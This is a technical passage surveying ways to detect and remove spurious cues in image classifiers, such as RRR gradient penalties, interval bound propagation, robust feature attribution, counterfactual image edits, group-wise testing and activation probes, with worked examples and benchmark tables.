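Heo and colleagues, who made the half-image test, found that RRR needs a smooth model. The worked example shows why. Suppose the gradient with respect to the cue is zero at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, and can change by at most $M$ per unit of $x$. The gradient can then rise to at most $M/2$, at the midpoint, before returning to zero, so the score changes by at most $M/4$. A change of 4 requires an $M$ of at least 16. If smoothing held $M$ to 1, the patch could move the probability only from about 0.47 to 0.53.

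Developers can't smooth a deep network's response to the cue without also weakening its response to real features, as happened in the half-image test.

The remedy of training on images whose marked pixels have changed would catch the switch in the worked example. Deleting the patch from a harmless mole while keeping the label raises the prediction error from 0.13 to 2.13, a difference that training can't overlook. Besides searching for the change that increases this error most, Heo and colleagues tried two other ways of choosing the change:

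- Add random noise to the marked region.
- Calculate a range that is guaranteed to contain every score the network could give as the marked pixels vary, and train on the worst end of it. This method is called interval bound propagation.

The calculated range always accounts for the worst change, which the search may miss. However, Heo and colleagues recommend calculating the range only for networks with fewer than four layers because the method scales badly to larger ones.

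They prove that this kind of training limits how far the irrelevant feature can move the output. The limit tightens as training covers more of the feature's possible values, without requiring a smoother model. Covering those values becomes hard when the marked region is large. Heo and colleagues show this for a linear model trained with random noise, in which $D$ irrelevant pixels each reveal the label exactly and one real feature reveals it less precisely. The real feature gets a weight of $K/(K+D)$, where $K$ measures its precision. With $K = 10$, the weight is 0.38 for 16 irrelevant pixels, the size of the grey squares, but 0.025 for 392 pixels, half of a digit image.

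The search and the calculated range both helped on real images. For the sugar beet leaves, Heo and colleagues replaced the background of the test images with an average value. They divided the skin lesions into three groups: benign without a patch, benign with a patch, and malignant. Each cell gives two percentages, the average accuracy over the two classes and then the accuracy on the worst group (for the leaves, the worse class).

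| Training | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 71.3 / 54.8 | 77.3 / 55.9 |
| Group DRO | 74.2 / 58.0 | 66.6 / 58.5 |
| RRR | 72.4 / 68.2 | 76.4 / 60.2 |
| Random noise | 76.3 / 64.5 | 77.1 / 55.2 |
| Search | 79.8 / 78.5 | 78.7 / 64.4 |
| Search and RRR | 79.4 / 76.7 | 79.6 / 67.5 |
| Calculated range and RRR | 81.7 / 80.1 | 78.4 / 65.2 |

The leaf results are more convincing, because changing the background should not affect a network that uses only the leaf. With the lesions, part of the gain may come from the classifier predicting "benign" more often. RRR raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered it on malignant ones from 79.6% to 63.2%. A developer could get a similar trade-off by raising the classifier's threshold for reporting cancer, without changing how it uses patches. Combining RRR with the search did better than RRR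 alone on both groups, with 69.6% accuracy on benign lesions and 70.4% on malignant ones.

Even then, benign lesions with a patch were much easier to classify than those without one (98.8% against 69.6%). Heo and colleagues suspect that the patched images are easier regardless of the patch, because they are at a smaller scale.

### Keeping the gradient small around each image

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but extend it beyond the training image. Their explanation error is the largest gradient on the marked pixels that occurs anywhere within a certain distance:

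$$L_{\text{exp}} = \max_{\|\xi\| < \epsilon}\; \big\| m \circ \nabla_x f(x + m \circ \xi) \big\|$$

Here $m$ is the mask of irrelevant pixels, $\xi$ is a change to them, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed. In the worked example, with the patch present, the method finds a gradient of only 0.027 when $\epsilon$ is 0.1, 1.4 when it is 0.3, and the full 20 when it is 0.5. The method therefore exposes the switch only if $\epsilon$ is large enough.

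Finding the true maximum is impractical, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by random sampling, a search, or interval bound propagation. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. "Small skin images" are medical images in which Ghitu and colleagues planted a cue the same way Ross and colleagues did in the digits.

| Training | Digits | Small skin images | Skin lesions (ISIC) | Leaves |
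|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22.4 | 48.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| RRR | 85.4 | 68.3 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Calculated range and RRR (Heo and colleagues) | 88.1 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| New penalty, random sampling | 88.9 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| New penalty, search | 89.5 | 70.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| New penalty, interval bounds | 94.7 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

The version with interval bounds did clearly better on the two planted cues. On the ISIC lesions, it did about as well as the older combined method, given a standard deviation of 9.2 points. Random sampling did best on the lesions, but its results on the leaves varied by 29 points between runs. For the ImageNet photographs that Heo and colleagues also used, Ghitu and colleagues report results only for sampling and search. The search version kept accuracy at 99.1%, the same as without correction, while RRR lowered it to 95.5%.

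They also calculated an upper limit on how much the gradient on the marked pixels could vary as those pixels changed, which is close to a direct measure of how much room a correction leaves for a hidden switch. On the small skin images, the limit was about 6,700 without correction and 5,800 after RRR, although RRR had raised worst-group accuracy by 20 points. With interval bounds, it was 1.3. The true variation may be far below these limits, and the interval-bound method trains on such bounds directly, so its low value is expected. But the RRR result shows that a penalty can improve a network considerably while doing little to rule out a hidden bias.

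*Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) compared the weights that models learned for each feature with the true weights, which the researchers knew because the data were synthetic. It reports that penalties worked in linear models when the false cue correlated only with features the developers knew about, but were less effective in neural networks. When the cue also correlated with unknown features, all the penalties failed except one that relied on accurate estimates of each feature's causal effect.

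### Changing the cue and watching the answer

Changing only the cue is the surest test for a hidden bias. In the worked example, deleting the patch exposes the bias that the gradient did not show. The test should compare probabilities as well as labels. Suppose the classifier also has real evidence, worth 3 points of score, that a mole is harmless. Deleting the patch then lowers the total score from 5 to 1 and the probability from 0.99 to 0.73. The label stays the same, so counting changed labels would miss the bias. For a borderline mole with only 1 point of real evidence, deleting the patch lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.27 and changes the label.

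Deletion works best for a cue that can be absent. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, trains a classifier on pictures in which a white corner square marks the cars. The classifier scored 98.0% on test images with the square and 63.0% without it. The textbook also checks whether maps would have revealed the problem. On images without the square, Grad-CAM's highest point still fell on the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a pixel-level saliency map. This is encouraging for Grad-CAM, but it conflicts with the experiment in which Grad-CAM highlighted a sheep and did not reveal the missing red square. The drop in accuracy is much easier to interpret than the maps.

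Inserting the cue into images of another class shows whether it can mislead the classifier. Bacha and George added a patch to test images of ships and left all other test images unchanged. They repeated the test on networks trained with different shares of patched images, which shows how reliance on the cue grows with its frequency. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) went further by showing models the cue with no object at all. Four ImageNet models assigned such pictures to the class that the cue usually accompanies. These pictures are ordinary photographs, so they avoid the unnatural look of a pasted patch.

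An image always has some background and some shade of grey, so the natural edit is to swap in the cue from another class, for example by exchanging the agar between images of healthy and infected leaves. Swapping also avoids the blank areas that deletion leaves.

### Testing every group

When editing images is impractical, developers can sort existing ones by class and cue and check each group separately. An ordinary test can miss large failures in some groups. Before correction, Delzer and Bender's network for cancer tissue scored 99.0% on validation images that contained the false cue in its usual place, but 9.2% on its worst group in a balanced test. Training accuracy didn't reveal the problem either, because the network had classified every training image correctly, including those in the rare groups.

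Average accuracy over the groups can also be misleading. Delzer and Bender corrected the network by projection on their second version of the cancer data, using group labels from clustered explanation maps. Average accuracy rose from 75.4% to 76.5%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 32.2%.

The groups also have to be large enough to measure their accuracy precisely. Delzer and Bender had two validation images in a rare group, so the measured accuracy for that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The balanced test set of squares had 400 images in each group, which keeps the standard error of each group's accuracy to at most 2.5 percentage points.

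Because the images were synthetic, the researchers could test more than four groups. They generated images with every combination of square and background brightness and plotted the uncorrected network's predictions, with square brightness on the horizontal axis. If the network used only the square, its prediction would change at a vertical line. The actual line was nearly horizontal because the network relied mostly on the background. After last-layer retraining, the plot looked almost the same. A grid like this also covers brightness values between those in the training data, so it would show if the prediction changed there.

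*UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, adds a useful control. It takes examples where the cue is present but the true label contradicts it, counts how often the model still predicts the cue's usual label, and compares this rate with the rate when the cue is absent. The same test would work for birds. Suppose a classifier calls 60 of 200 landbirds over water "waterbird", and 40 of 200 landbirds over land. The difference has a z-score of 2.3, and a difference at least this large in this direction would occur by chance about once in a hundred tests. Without the second count, a reader might attribute all 60 errors to the water. *UNMASK* uses this comparison as a quick first screen, then confirms suspected biases by generating edited examples.

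### Checking the explainer

An explainer that was not used in training is still a useful check if it tracks what networks actually use. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tests this by planting a coloured block in a share of the training images, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and training a separate classifier at each rate. As the classifiers come to depend on the block, their accuracy on clean images falls, and a good explainer should give less importance to the real features. For the explainer that *Hide and Seek* proposes, the correlation between accuracy on clean images and the importance given to real features was 0.85 on celebrity portraits and 0.82 on everyday photographs. None of the three versions of a competing method tracked reliance on the block consistently across both types of image. The researchers were testing their own explainer, but anyone can repeat the procedure before trusting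 an explainer's maps.

Two other recent papers look for cues across a whole dataset. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a model uses a suspected region, even when people can't see the cue there. It also cautions that the gains from many corrections may not last when the data really change. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) argues that pooling maps over a dataset assumes the cue works in the same place in every image. It therefore maps reliance image by image, then changes those regions in the trained model's input or internal features to see whether performance changes. The paper studies trained models as they are, but running the same test before and after a correction would show whether the correction had removed the cue's effect in only some images.

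Neither an edit nor a group test can rule out a replacement cue that nobody has thought of, such as the dark corners in the skin lesion photographs.

### A cue that is readable but not in use

Some researchers look for the cue inside the network by training a probe, usually a simple linear classifier, to predict the cue from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds after a correction, the activations still contain information about the cue, but the image classifier may no longer use it to make predictions.

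Even if a probe can read a cue from a classifier's activations, the later layers may not use it. Suppose the last hidden layer has two activations, one for a garment's shape and one for its colour, and the final layer weights them 2 and 0. A probe can read the colour perfectly from the second activation, but changing the colour does not change the score. In general, if the cue shifts the activations by $v$ and the final layer has weights $w$, the score changes by $w \cdot v$, but a probe's ability to detect $v$ does not depend on $w$.

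In an experiment in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026), the researchers coloured clothing images with ten colours and varied how strongly colour correlated with the label. Even when the colours were random, and so useless for the task, a probe could read them from the network's activations. The paper proposes probing a quantity related to the network's derivatives instead, and reports that colour was readable from this quantity only to the extent that colour helped with the task.

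The same distinction explains how last-layer retraining can work even though it leaves the cue as readable as before. According to *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), retraining changes how much each feature contributes to the output. The paper implies that this correction would always look like a failure when measured with a probe, despite its success on Waterbirds.

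To find out whether a network uses a readable cue, one has to change the cue inside the network and watch the output. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) does this by training a linear probe for the cue, then moving an image's activations step by step until the probe predicts with near certainty that the cue is present, or that it is absent. If the class score stays the same, the network is not using the signal that the probe found. The paper acknowledges that this method changes only the most obvious signal for the cue and may leave other traces. A network could use those traces, so a negative result here is weaker evidence than one from editing the image itself.
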